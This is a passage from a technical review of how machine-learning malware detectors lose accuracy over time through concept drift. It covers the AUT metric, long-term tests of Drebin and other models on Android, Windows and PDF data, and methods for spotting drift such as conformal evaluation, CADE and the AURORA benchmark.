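AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Each term is the average of two neighbouring months' scores, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. For monthly F1 scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, the neighbouring pairs average 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. These add up to 1.95, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.65.

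The full notation for AUT includes the measure and the period. AUT(F1, 48m), for instance, is the area under 48 monthly F1 scores. Scores for periods of different lengths are not comparable, since a longer test usually includes more of the decline. In the extended study, Drebin's AUT for F1 was 0.61 over the first 24 months and 0.50 over all 48.

The choice of measure also matters, because AUT for F1 can stay almost the same while the number of false alarms an analyst has to examine changes greatly. Kan and colleagues searched for the share of malware in the training data that gave the best F1, and chose 55% for Drebin. Over four years, this raised Drebin's AUT for F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51. Missed malware fell from 13,251 apps to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

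AUT also gives every month except the first and last the same weight, however few files it contains. Transcendent has only 75 apps for December 2016. When Chow and colleagues excluded that month, the AUT of HCC rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

### Different declines with the same AUT

A single average cannot describe the shape of a curve. These three invented detectors all have an AUT of 0.65:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT | Slope (points a month) |
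|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −10 |
| No change | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Late collapse | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.65 | −10 |

An operator choosing a detector for month 5 would want the one whose scores have not changed. The other detector's late collapse lowers its AUT less than it would lower a plain average, because the first and last months each belong to only one pair and so count half as much as the others. The plain average of its four scores would be 0.60.

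Computing AUT over shorter observation windows can reveal differences that a single overall score hides. In the extended study, Drebin and DeepDrebin had almost identical scores over four years, 0.50 and 0.49, but DeepDrebin was ahead in the second year, by 0.55 to 0.51, and Drebin in the third, by 0.39 to 0.35. Kan and colleagues also tried windows of three and six months and highlighted every difference of at least 0.02. That cutoff is a convention, not a test of significance, and small differences are more likely to be due to chance in short windows because they contain fewer malicious apps.

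The slope in the last column of the table is another remedy. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months, measured in percentage points of F1 per month. In the steady fall, every pair has a slope of −10, so the median is −10. In the late collapse, three pairs have a slope of zero and the others have slopes of −20, −30 and −60, so the median is halfway between 0 and −20, which is also −10.

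Detectors with nearly equal average scores can decline at different rates. Herzog and colleagues ran detectors for 30 months on an extended version of Hypercube, updating each one monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. DeepDrebin averaged an F1 of 38.5% and CADE, another neural network, averaged 38.3%, but DeepDrebin lost 1.23 points a month and CADE lost 0.81. If both declined at a constant rate, CADE would gain about 12 points on DeepDrebin between the first month and the last.

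A median slope is largely unaffected by isolated bad months, which helps when a month has few files, but it can also miss a real collapse. If a detector held the same score for eleven months and failed in the twelfth, 55 of the 66 pairs of months would have a slope of zero, and so the median would also be zero. The monthly curve would show the failure.

A detector's slope also depends on the dataset. All the detectors on Hypercube declined, by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month. When Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on APIGraph, every slope was within 0.12 points of zero.

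### Testing more than one period

AUT and the slope both describe one training period and the test period that follows it, so a detector can score well because of a lucky choice of years. Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck. In their four year-by-year tests on Transcendent, MalScan, which uses the graph of calls between an app's functions, had an AUT of 0.42 on 2016 and 0.83 on 2018. It beat Drebin in the 2018 test but did worse in the other three, so anyone who used only the last pair of years would have chosen the wrong detector for most of the period.

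They propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive splits, which they call A-AUT. On Transcendent, A-AUT was 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan. The mean makes comparison easier, and the standard deviation shows how much the result depends on the years chosen. However, the standard deviation is a rough estimate because there are only four splits.

Tegegn and Rubin also moved their tests forward through time, training on two years of data and testing on the next two. On Google Play apps, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across detectors and periods. Each of their six detectors came first on some measure in at least one split.

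The spread matters just as much when a paper claims an improvement. McFadden and colleagues report that DRMD, without retraining or the option to withhold a verdict, improved AUT by an average of 5.18 ± 5.44 points over the best competing method. That average covers four settings, made up of two datasets with two feature sets each. DRMD gained between 5 and 11 points in three of them, but scored 3.70 points below the best competing method on the Hypercube dataset with Drebin's features.

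### A checklist for published accuracy claims

Many published results will fail at least one of these checks. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the Android malware datasets they surveyed broke three or more of their recommendations.

- Check that every training file is older than every test file, and that the researchers chose features, settings and thresholds without using the test period. Treat a cross-validation score as an estimate for a world without drift.
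- Check that the malware and goodware in each test month come from the same dates and the same source.
- Find the share of malware in the test. If it is higher than in the setting where the detector will run, recalculate precision and F1 from recall and the false-positive rate. If the paper gives only accuracy or F1, this may be impossible.
- Look for monthly scores and the number of malicious files behind each one. An AUT without its measure and period means little.
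- See how many training periods the researchers tried and how much the results varied between them. A gain smaller than that variation may be luck.
- Ignore comparisons with scores copied from other papers. Competing detectors need to run on exactly the same files.
- Look for a deliberately crude baseline, such as Tegegn and Rubin's classifier based on package names. If it scores nearly as well as the new detector, the test may reward shortcuts that have nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

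## How fast accuracy falls when a detector is left alone

The most direct way to measure time decay is to train a model once, never update it, and test it on samples from each later month or year. In such tests on Android, F1 usually falls by about half within a few years, mostly because the model misses more malware. Losses have been much smaller in tests on Windows programs and PDF files, but those tests covered shorter periods.

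### Four years with an unchanged Drebin model

Kan and colleagues trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and did not update them during the four-year test. The table gives AUT for F1.

| Test year | DeepDrebin | Drebin | Drebin by quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75, 0.74, 0.74, 0.62 |
| 2016 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.57, 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.46, 0.44 |
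| 2018 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.55, 0.14 |

Drebin's quarterly scores are less regular than its yearly scores, which suggest a steep decline that levels off. Its score hardly changed for nine months, reached a low in early 2017, recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and then collapsed. DeepDrebin's score fell to 0.13 in the same quarter as Drebin's collapse, so the cause was probably the files rather than either learning algorithm.

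Most of the early loss was in recall. Over the first two years, Drebin's recall averaged only 0.49, while its precision stayed stable, averaging 0.85, and dropped later. An outdated detector of this kind fails mainly by missing new malware, which its operator may not notice, whereas a surge of false alarms would be obvious.

Later apps may be harder for any model to classify, which could explain some of the decline. To test this, Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps available by then. The retrained model's AUT over the four years was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged model and an F1 of 0.85 in cross-validation. Most of the loss therefore came from not retraining the model, although the retrained model also had more training data.

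### LAMDA and the years from 2013 to 2025

Haque and colleagues ran a longer test on their LAMDA dataset. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for a baseline test. They then tested the models on 2016–2017 and 2018–2025, since AndroZoo had no valid entries for 2015. These are the results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, in percent:

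| | Held-out months, 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 59.5 ± 28.2 | 47.2 ± 27.3 |
| Recall | 98.3 ± 0.3 | 49.5 ± 30.8 | 35.9 ± 23.0 |
| False-positive rate | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.0 |

Changing the learning algorithm made little difference. The other three models, including a neural network and a linear support vector machine, had average F1 scores between 42% and 48% in the last period.

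The 97.5% baseline is inflated because the models had already trained on apps from 2014 when they classified the held-out apps from December 2013. This breaks the rule that training data must predate test data. The baseline is therefore closer to a cross-validation score than to a measure of accuracy on future apps, and part of the drop to 59.5% comes from removing that advantage.

The large spreads for the later periods mostly reflect differences between years. The middle column averages only two years, so its mean and spread imply that recall was roughly 80% in 2016 and 19% in 2017. Haque and colleagues also report a sharp drop between those years. F1 improved in 2019–2022 and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. Few years were therefore close to the 47% average.

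The share of apps that were malware also changed, from 48% in 2022 to 0.05% in 2025. The next table shows how this affects F1 by applying the same recall (35.9%) and false-positive rate (1.3%) to the apps from each of five years.

| Year | Malware | Goodware | F1 with an unchanged detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21,359 | 77,785 | 0.51 |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 44,768 | 0.52 |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 46,462 | 0.50 |
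| 2024 | 794 | 47,633 | 0.34 |
| 2025 | 23 | 44,640 | 0.03 |

The scarcity of malware alone could lower F1 from 0.50 in 2023 to 0.34 in 2024, even if the model aged no further. Scarcity cannot explain the poor result in 2017, because malware was still common enough then for its share of the apps to have little effect on F1. Even recall is unreliable for 2025, because there are so few malicious apps that detecting or missing one changes it by more than four percentage points.

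The labels for 2017 are also unusually doubtful. When Haque and colleagues compared the original labels with newer VirusTotal results, about 5% of that year's malware now counted as benign and 24% had lost more than half its detections, compared with 0.4% and 3% for 2016. Some of the apps the model missed in 2017 may not have been malware, but this could explain only part of the roughly 60-point drop in recall.

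A separate experiment is further evidence that the decline is real. Haque and colleagues made ten versions of the dataset, each limited to malware flagged by a specific number of antivirus engines, from four to thirteen. With exactly four engines, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.85 in the baseline test to 0.24 in 2016–2017 and 0.13 in 2018–2025. With exactly thirteen, it fell from 0.84 to 0.21 in 2016–2017 and was 0.23 in 2018–2025. Scores were low partly because each version had much less malware, but they declined in all ten versions.

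Haque and colleagues also repeated the main test on the older APIGraph dataset. After training on 2012 apps, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% in 2013 to 67% in 2014, then averaged 68% in 2015–2018. The two tests used similar models and overlapping years, so the choice of dataset can determine whether F1 falls by about a fifth or by half.

### Whether other features last longer

Drebin and LAMDA use static features, such as permissions and function names, which change when developers adopt new tools. A program's behaviour or structure might change more slowly. The dataset *McNdroid* allows a direct comparison because it has three kinds of features for every app. The static features resemble Drebin's. The dynamic features record what an app did in a sandbox, a closed environment for running suspicious programs. The third kind describes the app's call graph, a map of which functions call which others.

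The researchers trained models only on 2013 apps. The table gives average F1 scores for LightGBM, in percent.

| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Dynamic | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Call graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Static and call graph, in one model | 91.9 | 39.5 | 48.0 |
| All three, in separate models with combined scores | 92.6 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

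No kind of feature prevented the decline, though static features did best in every period. This fits the earlier comparison of static features and system-call counts, in which neither had a consistent advantage. The call-graph features changed most between 2013 and 2025, perhaps because Android updates add and retire functions.

Combining static and call-graph features helped in the last test period, but a developer in 2014 could not have known this. The best method that year combined the scores of three separate models, and it later did worse than static features alone. *McNdroid* bases its headline results on whichever combination scored best in each test period, so they overstate the performance a developer choosing in advance could expect.

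Models that each used one of the three kinds of features also came to disagree more about the same apps. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every app belongs to one class, as in 2024–2025, but the model with dynamic features also disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps in those years, which is a large share.

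For LightGBM with static features, ROC-AUC fell much less than F1. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50%. It fell from 98% in 2014 to 82% in 2016–2017 and was 84% in 2018–2025. Much of the later malware still scored above most benign apps but below the old threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of it without retraining, but would also cause more false alarms.

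### Windows programs and PDF files

Joyce and colleagues trained the EMBER2024 model on 52 weeks of files. It caught 94.48% of malware from the next 12 weeks at a 1% false-positive rate, and they concluded that the model's features resist drift over a few weeks. Their results do not show a rate of decline, because they reported one score for all 12 weeks and no comparable score for files from the training period.

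EMBER2024 also permits a comparison of file types with the same dates, labelling rule and learning algorithm. Joyce and colleagues trained a separate model for each type and measured the area under the precision-recall curve:

| File type | Area |
|---|---|
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 |
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.999 |
| Windows, .NET | 0.998 |
| Linux programs | 0.993 |
| PDF files | 0.993 |
| Android apps | 0.988 |

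Android has the lowest score, but the difference is small. The three Windows models could use all the EMBER features, while the Android, Linux and PDF models had only general ones such as byte counts and text patterns. Android still scored below Linux and PDF, which suggests that Android malware was somewhat harder to recognise from those general features, but not that the Android model was ageing faster.

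Kan and colleagues ran a longer Windows test with EMBER data from 2017 and 2018. They trained a boosted-tree model on the first three months and left it unchanged for 21 months. Its AUT for F1 was 0.80. F1 dropped after January 2018, mainly because recall fell, and then settled at a lower level. EMBER's creators deliberately added more elusive malware to the 2018 data, so some of the drop reflects their choice of files rather than a change in the malware in circulation.

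For PDF files, Kan and colleagues used data from Hidost, a tool that represents a document by the paths through its internal structure. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on four weeks of files from 2012 and tested it on the next ten weeks. Its AUT for F1 was 0.97, with small dips in weeks 3 and 5. They suggest that the features may be robust, since many malicious PDFs attack through embedded JavaScript, or that ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear.

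### Why Android detectors seem to age faster

Kan and colleagues attribute the differences between platforms to the pace of change in the software. Android apps come from many stores and depend on a system that changes quickly. Windows has had a slower development cycle, and the PDF format is stable. This is plausible, but the three tests also differed in other ways that affect F1:

| | Android | Windows | PDF |
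|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 48 months | 21 months | 10 weeks |
| Engines needed for a malware label | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| Malware in the dataset | 10% | 37% | 7% |
| Features | Permissions, function names, addresses | File structure, byte counts, strings | Structural paths |
| AUT for F1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Test length accounts for part of the gap. Over its first 24 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.61, which is closer to the Windows result than its four-year score is. Drebin's quarterly F1 was nearly constant for the first nine months, so Kan and colleagues would also have found almost no decline if they had stopped their Android test after ten weeks. The PDF test and the 12-week EMBER2024 test are therefore too short to show that detectors for those files stay accurate for longer.

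The labelling makes the Windows results look better, because the 40-engine rule excludes much of the new and unusual malware that an old model would be most likely to miss. The larger share of malware in the Windows data also raises F1.

The choice of features could make accuracy fall faster or slower. Drebin relies on exact names, so a function or address that developers abandon contributes nothing to a later app's score. EMBER's byte counts and header measurements can still be computed when a program uses new functions, although their values may change. Kan and colleagues did not test both kinds of features on the same platform over the same period, so their results cannot separate the effect of features from that of the operating system.

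A fair comparison would use the same labelling rule, malware share and test length for each platform, and measure the loss from a baseline instead of comparing final scores. The existing tests are consistent with slower decay on Windows, but the evidence is much weaker than the gap between 0.50 and 0.80 makes it appear.

### New families, new versions and changing proportions

Researchers disagree about the main cause of drift. Kalný and colleagues point to changes within existing families, such as new functions and methods of hiding code. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) lists the arrival of new families as the most common cause. It also describes a third process, in which families rise and fall in popularity as attackers follow trends. Drift can then reverse, because an old model does better when a family from its training data returns.

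Yearly counts in *McNdroid* fit this third explanation for part of the period. Of the dataset's ten largest families, nine were already established in 2013 and one, Dnotua, was almost absent at first. The shares below come from the yearly counts.

| | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine established families, share of malware | 74% | 53% | 10% | 6% | 24% |
| Dnotua, share of malware | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 1% |
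| Families seen for the first time | 94 | 159 | 87 | 132 | 261 |

Changes in F1 do not track the number of new families. In LAMDA, which has similar family counts for these years, F1 fell sharply in 2017, when few new families appeared, and improved in 2019, when many did. F1 more closely follows the share of malware from established families, which collapsed in 2017 and partly recovered in 2019, while Dnotua rose and then fell. Some old files may have reached the archive late, so the recovery does not necessarily mean that attackers had revived old malware.

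However, this explanation is incomplete. The nine families made up only 5% of malware in 2021, yet Haque and colleagues count 2021 among the better years. Most of that year's malware did not belong to any recognised family with more than one member, so family counts are weak evidence of whether it resembled the training data.

*Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, by Chow and colleagues, separates new families from new versions of existing ones more directly. Most of the loss in their data came from two families, Dnotua, which was new, and Airpush, which had changed. Whether new families or new versions matter more therefore depends on which families are common.

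Haque and colleagues' results for Airpush appear to conflict with this. They compared each family's features from one year to the next and found that Airpush's were fairly stable, whereas Dnotua's changed abruptly around 2017–2018. Both findings can be right, because a family may keep most of its features but lose the few a detector relies on, and small yearly changes can add up over several years.

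Singh and colleagues found that three Windows families changed very little. *FARM* (2026), a paper on classifying malware into families, draws the more hopeful conclusion that some detectors may not need to adapt to drift. That could be true of a detector aimed at a few stable families, but a general detector must also handle changes in which families are common.

Over short periods, new families may have little effect on the overall score even if a detector detects them poorly. The EMBER2024 model did worse on the 75 families absent from its training data, but they had only 2,709 files, less than 1% of the malware in the test. Missing all of these files would lower recall by less than one percentage point. The true share of unfamiliar malware was probably higher, because this count excludes new families with fewer than ten files and malware with no family label.

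Platform changes can lower recall without adding false alarms. Suppose a Drebin-style model has learned a weight of 0.8 for a permission that was common in malware, and Android then retires that permission. A malicious app built for the new version scores 0.8 lower, which may put it below the detection threshold. A harmless app that once used the permission loses the same amount, so a false alarm becomes less likely. The same would happen if malware authors stopped using a feature.

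Haque and colleagues suggest that the false-positive rate stayed low in LAMDA because goodware behaves more consistently over time. But in *McNdroid*, the features of goodware moved further from their 2013 values than those of malware did. Goodware evidently can change a great deal without causing an old model to misclassify it. This would also explain why Chow and colleagues gained so little from adding new goodware to the training data.

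### Whether a detector has a half-life

A half-life is the time in which a quantity falls by half, and it is a useful summary only if that time is the same at every stage of the decline. For a detector's F1, this would mean

F(t) = F(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where F(0) is the starting score, t is the time since then and h is the half-life. Drebin's yearly scores do not follow this formula. The fall from 0.72 to 0.51 implies a half-life of about 2.0 years, and the fall from 0.51 to 0.39 implies about 2.6 years. In the fourth year, the score did not fall at all, so the implied half-life is infinite.

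F1 also cannot be expected to approach zero in this way, since even flagging every app would score 0.18 when 10% of apps are malware. F1 can fall by half if malware becomes rarer, even when the model has not aged.

Drebin trained on 2014 apps first fell below half its starting F1 in the first quarter of 2017, when it scored 0.31, compared with 0.75 in its first test quarter. Its F1 was above half the starting value again from July 2017 until its final collapse in late 2018. LightGBM trained on LAMDA's 2013–2014 apps also appears to have fallen below half its starting F1 in 2017, as does the *McNdroid* model with static features, which was trained only on 2013 apps. That model's average and spread for 2016–2017 imply an F1 of about 72% in 2016 and 9% in 2017.

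The three models had aged for different lengths of time by 2017, but all did badly that year. The timing of the drop seems to depend more on events that year, including the rise of Dnotua, than on a fixed rate of ageing. The three results are also not independent, because all the apps came from AndroZoo. On APIGraph, LightGBM never lost half its F1, even in the sixth year after training.

These results support a rough estimate that F1 falls by half in two to four years for Android models trained on apps from around 2013–2014, with at least one clear exception. They do not support an estimate for models trained today. The longest of these Windows tests lasted 21 months and produced no comparable loss, and the PDF test was far too short to tell.

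An operator will usually need to act long before F1 has halved. With a minimum acceptable F1 of 0.70, Drebin would have failed in the last quarter of its first test year. It is more useful to measure how long a detector keeps its recall above a chosen minimum, at a fixed false-positive rate, than to measure its half-life. Repeating that measurement for detectors trained on data from different years would show how much the result depends on the starting year.

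## Spotting drift before the true labels arrive

Recall and F1 need true labels, which can take months to settle. Until then, an operator has only the incoming files, the detector's verdicts and the scores behind them. Drift monitors use these to warn of drift. Some score individual files so that the operator can withhold a doubtful verdict and pass the file to an analyst, which is called selective classification, or rejection. Others compare data from whole weeks or months and raise an alarm about the model.

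The simplest drift signal for a single file is the detector's confidence. Many neural networks end in a softmax function, which converts their outputs into class probabilities that add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 indicate a doubtful case, while 0.99 and 0.01 indicate a clear one. Yang, Guo and colleagues explain in *CADE* why this signal can fail for new kinds of malware. The probabilities show only which known class fits better, so a file from an unknown family may fit neither class well yet still get 0.99 for one because the other fits much worse.

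### Conformal evaluation

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, introduced a method called conformal evaluation, which compares a new file with earlier files from the class the detector has assigned to it. Barbero and colleagues developed it into a framework called Transcendent, the same name as their dataset. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less a file resembles the earlier files of a class. For Drebin, this can be the file's distance from the decision boundary with a minus sign, so that files near the boundary get the highest scores.
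2. Compute the measure for calibration files, whose labels are known, using a model that did not train on them.
3. Compute the p-value of the new file, which is the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own.
4. Withhold the verdict if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

If S is the set of calibration scores and α* is the new file's score, then:

p = (number of scores α in S with α ≥ α*) / (number of scores in S)

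Suppose five calibration apps in the goodware class lie 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2 from the boundary, so their scores are −2.0, −1.5, −1.1, −0.6 and −0.2. The detector labels a new app goodware at a distance of 0.4, which scores −0.4. Only one calibration score, −0.2, is at least as high, so p = 1/5 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the operator withholds this verdict. For another app at a distance of 1.8, four of the five scores are at least as high, so p = 0.8 and the operator keeps the verdict.

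Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds by trying random pairs on the calibration data. Among the pairs that rejected less than 15% of files, they kept the one with the best F1 on accepted files.

The original method retrains the model once for every training file, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They proposed two versions that need less processor time. The inductive version (ICE) sets aside one part of the training data for calibration. It took 11.5 processor hours, but its quality depends on which files end up in that part. The cross-conformal version (CCE), which took 36.6 hours, divides the data into several parts, uses each in turn for calibration and takes a majority vote.

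Barbero and colleagues found that the original experiments by Jordaney and colleagues had made drift too easy to spot. Those experiments simulated drift by joining two separate Android datasets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 697 between their training and test malware. It averaged 190 in Barbero and colleagues' data, where the drift was natural.

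In the toy example, a third app at a distance of 3.0 from the boundary would get a p-value of 1, because every calibration app is closer to the boundary. It would count as perfectly typical goodware even if it were unlike anything in the training data. A measure based on distance from the centre of the class could flag it.

### Distance from known classes

CADE, built by Yang and colleagues, measures this kind of distance. Distances between raw feature vectors mean little when there are thousands of features, most of them zero. CADE therefore trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each vector into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An extra term in the training objective moves the compressed vectors of files in the same class closer together and those of files in different classes further apart.

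For each class c, CADE finds the centre of the compressed training files and their median distance from it, m_c. It then computes MAD_c, the median absolute deviation, which describes how much those distances typically vary. If a new file lies at distance d_c from each centre, its drift score is:

A = the smallest value of |d_c − m_c| / MAD_c over all classes

CADE flags the file if A exceeds 3.5. For example, if a class has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, a file at a distance of 4 scores (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4 for that class. CADE flags the file if it also scores above 3.5 for every other class.

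Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious apps from eight families, leaving one family at a time out of the training data. The average F1 for detecting the missing family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend. CADE did worse when the missing family was FakeInstaller, because it also flagged many newer versions of two known families. In a separate test on a security company's Windows malware, CADE was trained on 10 families and scored 0.95 with 160 unseen ones.

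These are strong results for recognising new families, which is a different task from finding a detector's mistakes. The Android test contained only malware, and a detector may correctly flag a new family as malware. CADE's autoencoder is also separate from the detector, so it can react to changes in features that the detector barely uses.

CADE can also show an analyst what has changed. It looks for a small set of features that would bring the file close to the nearest class if they took the values of a typical member. For the family FakeDoc, replacing these features' values cut the average distance from 5.36 to 0.07. A method that explains the decision boundary cut it only to 3.96.

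### Contrastive pseudo-loss

The HCC detector comes from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), which reports improvements over all earlier methods. A training loss measures how badly a model's output fits the true label. HCC has no true label for a new file, so it computes the loss from its own predicted label instead. A high value of this pseudo-loss means that the predicted label fits poorly with the labelled files nearby.

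Herzog and colleagues give the calculation in full. HCC finds the 1,023 labelled files nearest to the new one in its compressed space and adds three terms:

- the average squared distance to neighbours with the same label as the verdict, minus 10
- 20 minus the average squared distance to neighbours with the opposite label
- 100 × −ln(q), where q is the probability HCC gives to its verdict

If either of the first two terms is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose the average squared distances are 12 and 15, and q is 0.9. The terms are then 2, 5 and 10.5, so the pseudo-loss is 17.5. If q were 0.5, the last term alone would be 69.

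The pseudo-loss can miss mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. If a malicious app is surrounded by harmless ones, their labels match the classifier's wrong prediction, so all three terms are small.

### Tests on errors and on whole batches

Several general-purpose tests check a stream of numbers for changes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate. After i labelled files with an error rate of p, it computes the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by twice the stored s, and declares drift when the excess reaches three times the stored s. For example, if p + s was lowest after 1,000 files, with an error rate of 5%, the stored s is 0.7 percentage points and DDM declares drift when p + s passes 7.1%. A variant, EDDM, tracks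 the gaps between errors instead.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older values.

*Online Learning-Based Android Malware Detection Using API Call Graphs and Drift Detection* (Daawar Hussain and Muzaffar, 2025) paired these three tests with various models and reached up to 96.01% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the apps were malware, since a classifier that labeled every app benign would be 90% accurate if a tenth were malicious.

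The main problem is that true labels for malware usually arrive late. Kalný and colleagues note that this limits the usefulness of tests on error rates. First-day antivirus verdicts are no substitute for true labels, because a detector that misses the same new malware as the antivirus engines would appear to be right.

Drift tests on features or classifier scores need no labels. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency*, propose comparing each week's Windows files with a fixed earlier period. One of their tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their protocol measures how many weeks pass between a significant drop in performance and the alarm, at a matched false-alarm rate. Matching the rate makes this a useful standard for any monitor, because frequent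 alarms will eventually coincide with a real drop by chance.

Even a perfect check of this kind detects only a change in the files or scores, which may not affect the classifier's verdicts. In *McNdroid*, goodware features changed more than malware features, but most of the decline in classifier performance in such studies comes from missed malware.

### Comparing decision rules across time

Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive two-month windows of EMBER2024 and checked whether the trees' rules changed. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "high entropy and a certain import". Each rule gets one unit of importance, split equally among its conditions. If a second rule tests only entropy, entropy gets 1.5 units in total and the import 0.5, or 75% and 25%. The researchers compared these shares between windows and correlated the differences with the change in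 accuracy in the next window.

The best results came from trees that separated two malware families, where the rank correlation averaged 0.42 over six families and ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. The correlation for Transcendent's rejection rate there averaged 0.23 with ICE and −0.08 with CCE. For trees that separated a family from goodware, which is closer to malware detection, no measure worked reliably. One had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another.

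Each correlation is based on only a few windows, so chance could explain much of the variation. The method can show an analyst how the detection logic has changed, but it needs labelled files to train each new tree, so it can't give a warning before the labels arrive.

### AURORA's test of sixteen confidence scores

These methods all assume that mistakes are more common among files with high uncertainty scores. Herzog and colleagues tested this assumption with an evaluation framework called AURORA, in a version revised by October 2026. Using the extended Hypercube dataset, they trained models on 67,953 apps from 2021 and simulated deployment on 157,012 apps from 2022 to 2024. Each month, every model classified the new apps and then received labels for the 400 it ranked most uncertain. They used the first six months to set thresholds and reported results for the next 30, averaged over five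 runs.

The study covers ten classifiers and sixteen scores, because HCC and CADE have two scores each, and Drebin and DeepDrebin are also scored with ICE and CCE. Of the four classifiers that are new here, SecSVM is a linear model that limits the size of each weight, RAMDA combines an autoencoder with a detector, TIF looks for patterns that stay stable over time, and MalCertain uses uncertainty to correct likely mistakes.

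The main measure of ranking quality is the excess area under the risk–coverage curve. The tester sorts a month's verdicts from most to least confident, computes the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. Suppose one of five verdicts is wrong. If it is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.20, which average 0.04. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, which average 0.46. The excess is the average minus the lowest average any order could give, so it is 0.42 in the second case. The table shows the excess multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

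The "Errors in top 400" column gives the share of a month's errors found among that month's 400 most uncertain apps. Random selection would find 11.7% of the errors. The last two columns come from a separate simulation of withholding verdicts. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues set the threshold to the value that would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month over the previous six months.

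| Classifier and score | Mean F1 (%) | F1 change per month (points) | Excess area (×100) | Errors in top 400 (%) | F1 change on accepted apps (points) | Verdicts withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5 | −0.93 | 5.41 | 30.6 | +0.1 | 10.3 |
| RAMDA | 41.5 | −0.89 | 6.15 | 30.1 | −7.3 | 11.2 |
| HCC, class probability | 39.1 | −1.04 | 5.36 | 27.4 | −13.3 | 10.2 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | −1.04 | 7.12 | 17.2 | +4.1 | 16.2 |
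| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | −1.23 | 4.53 | 30.3 | −7.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepDrebin, CCE | 38.4 | −1.33 | 4.70 | 26.7 | +7.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepDrebin, ICE | 37.7 | −1.23 | 4.87 | 25.3 | +6.4 | 11.2 |
| CADE, class probability | 38.3 | −0.81 | 7.04 | 21.4 | −35.5 | 23.6 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | −0.81 | 8.20 | 18.0 | +4.2 | 12.7 |
| TIF | 38.3 | −1.20 | 5.68 | 27.5 | −18.1 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | −0.82 | 4.99 | 29.6 | −13.0 | 10.9 |
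| Drebin, CCE | 32.2 | −1.33 | 5.17 | 27.2 | +6.1 | 9.9 |
| Drebin, ICE | 31.5 | −1.34 | 5.24 | 27.2 | +6.0 | 9.9 |
| Drebin | 30.4 | −1.32 | 5.18 | 29.7 | −7.3 | 10.1 |
| MalCertain | 29.7 | −1.33 | 6.35 | 28.4 | −5.0 | 9.1 |
| SecSVM | 26.8 | −1.61 | 5.61 | 27.4 | −4.3 | 9.6 |

F1 declined in all 80 runs despite the monthly updates. All sixteen scores were better than chance for finding errors, but with any of them, an analyst who checked the 400 top-ranked apps would miss more than two thirds of the errors.

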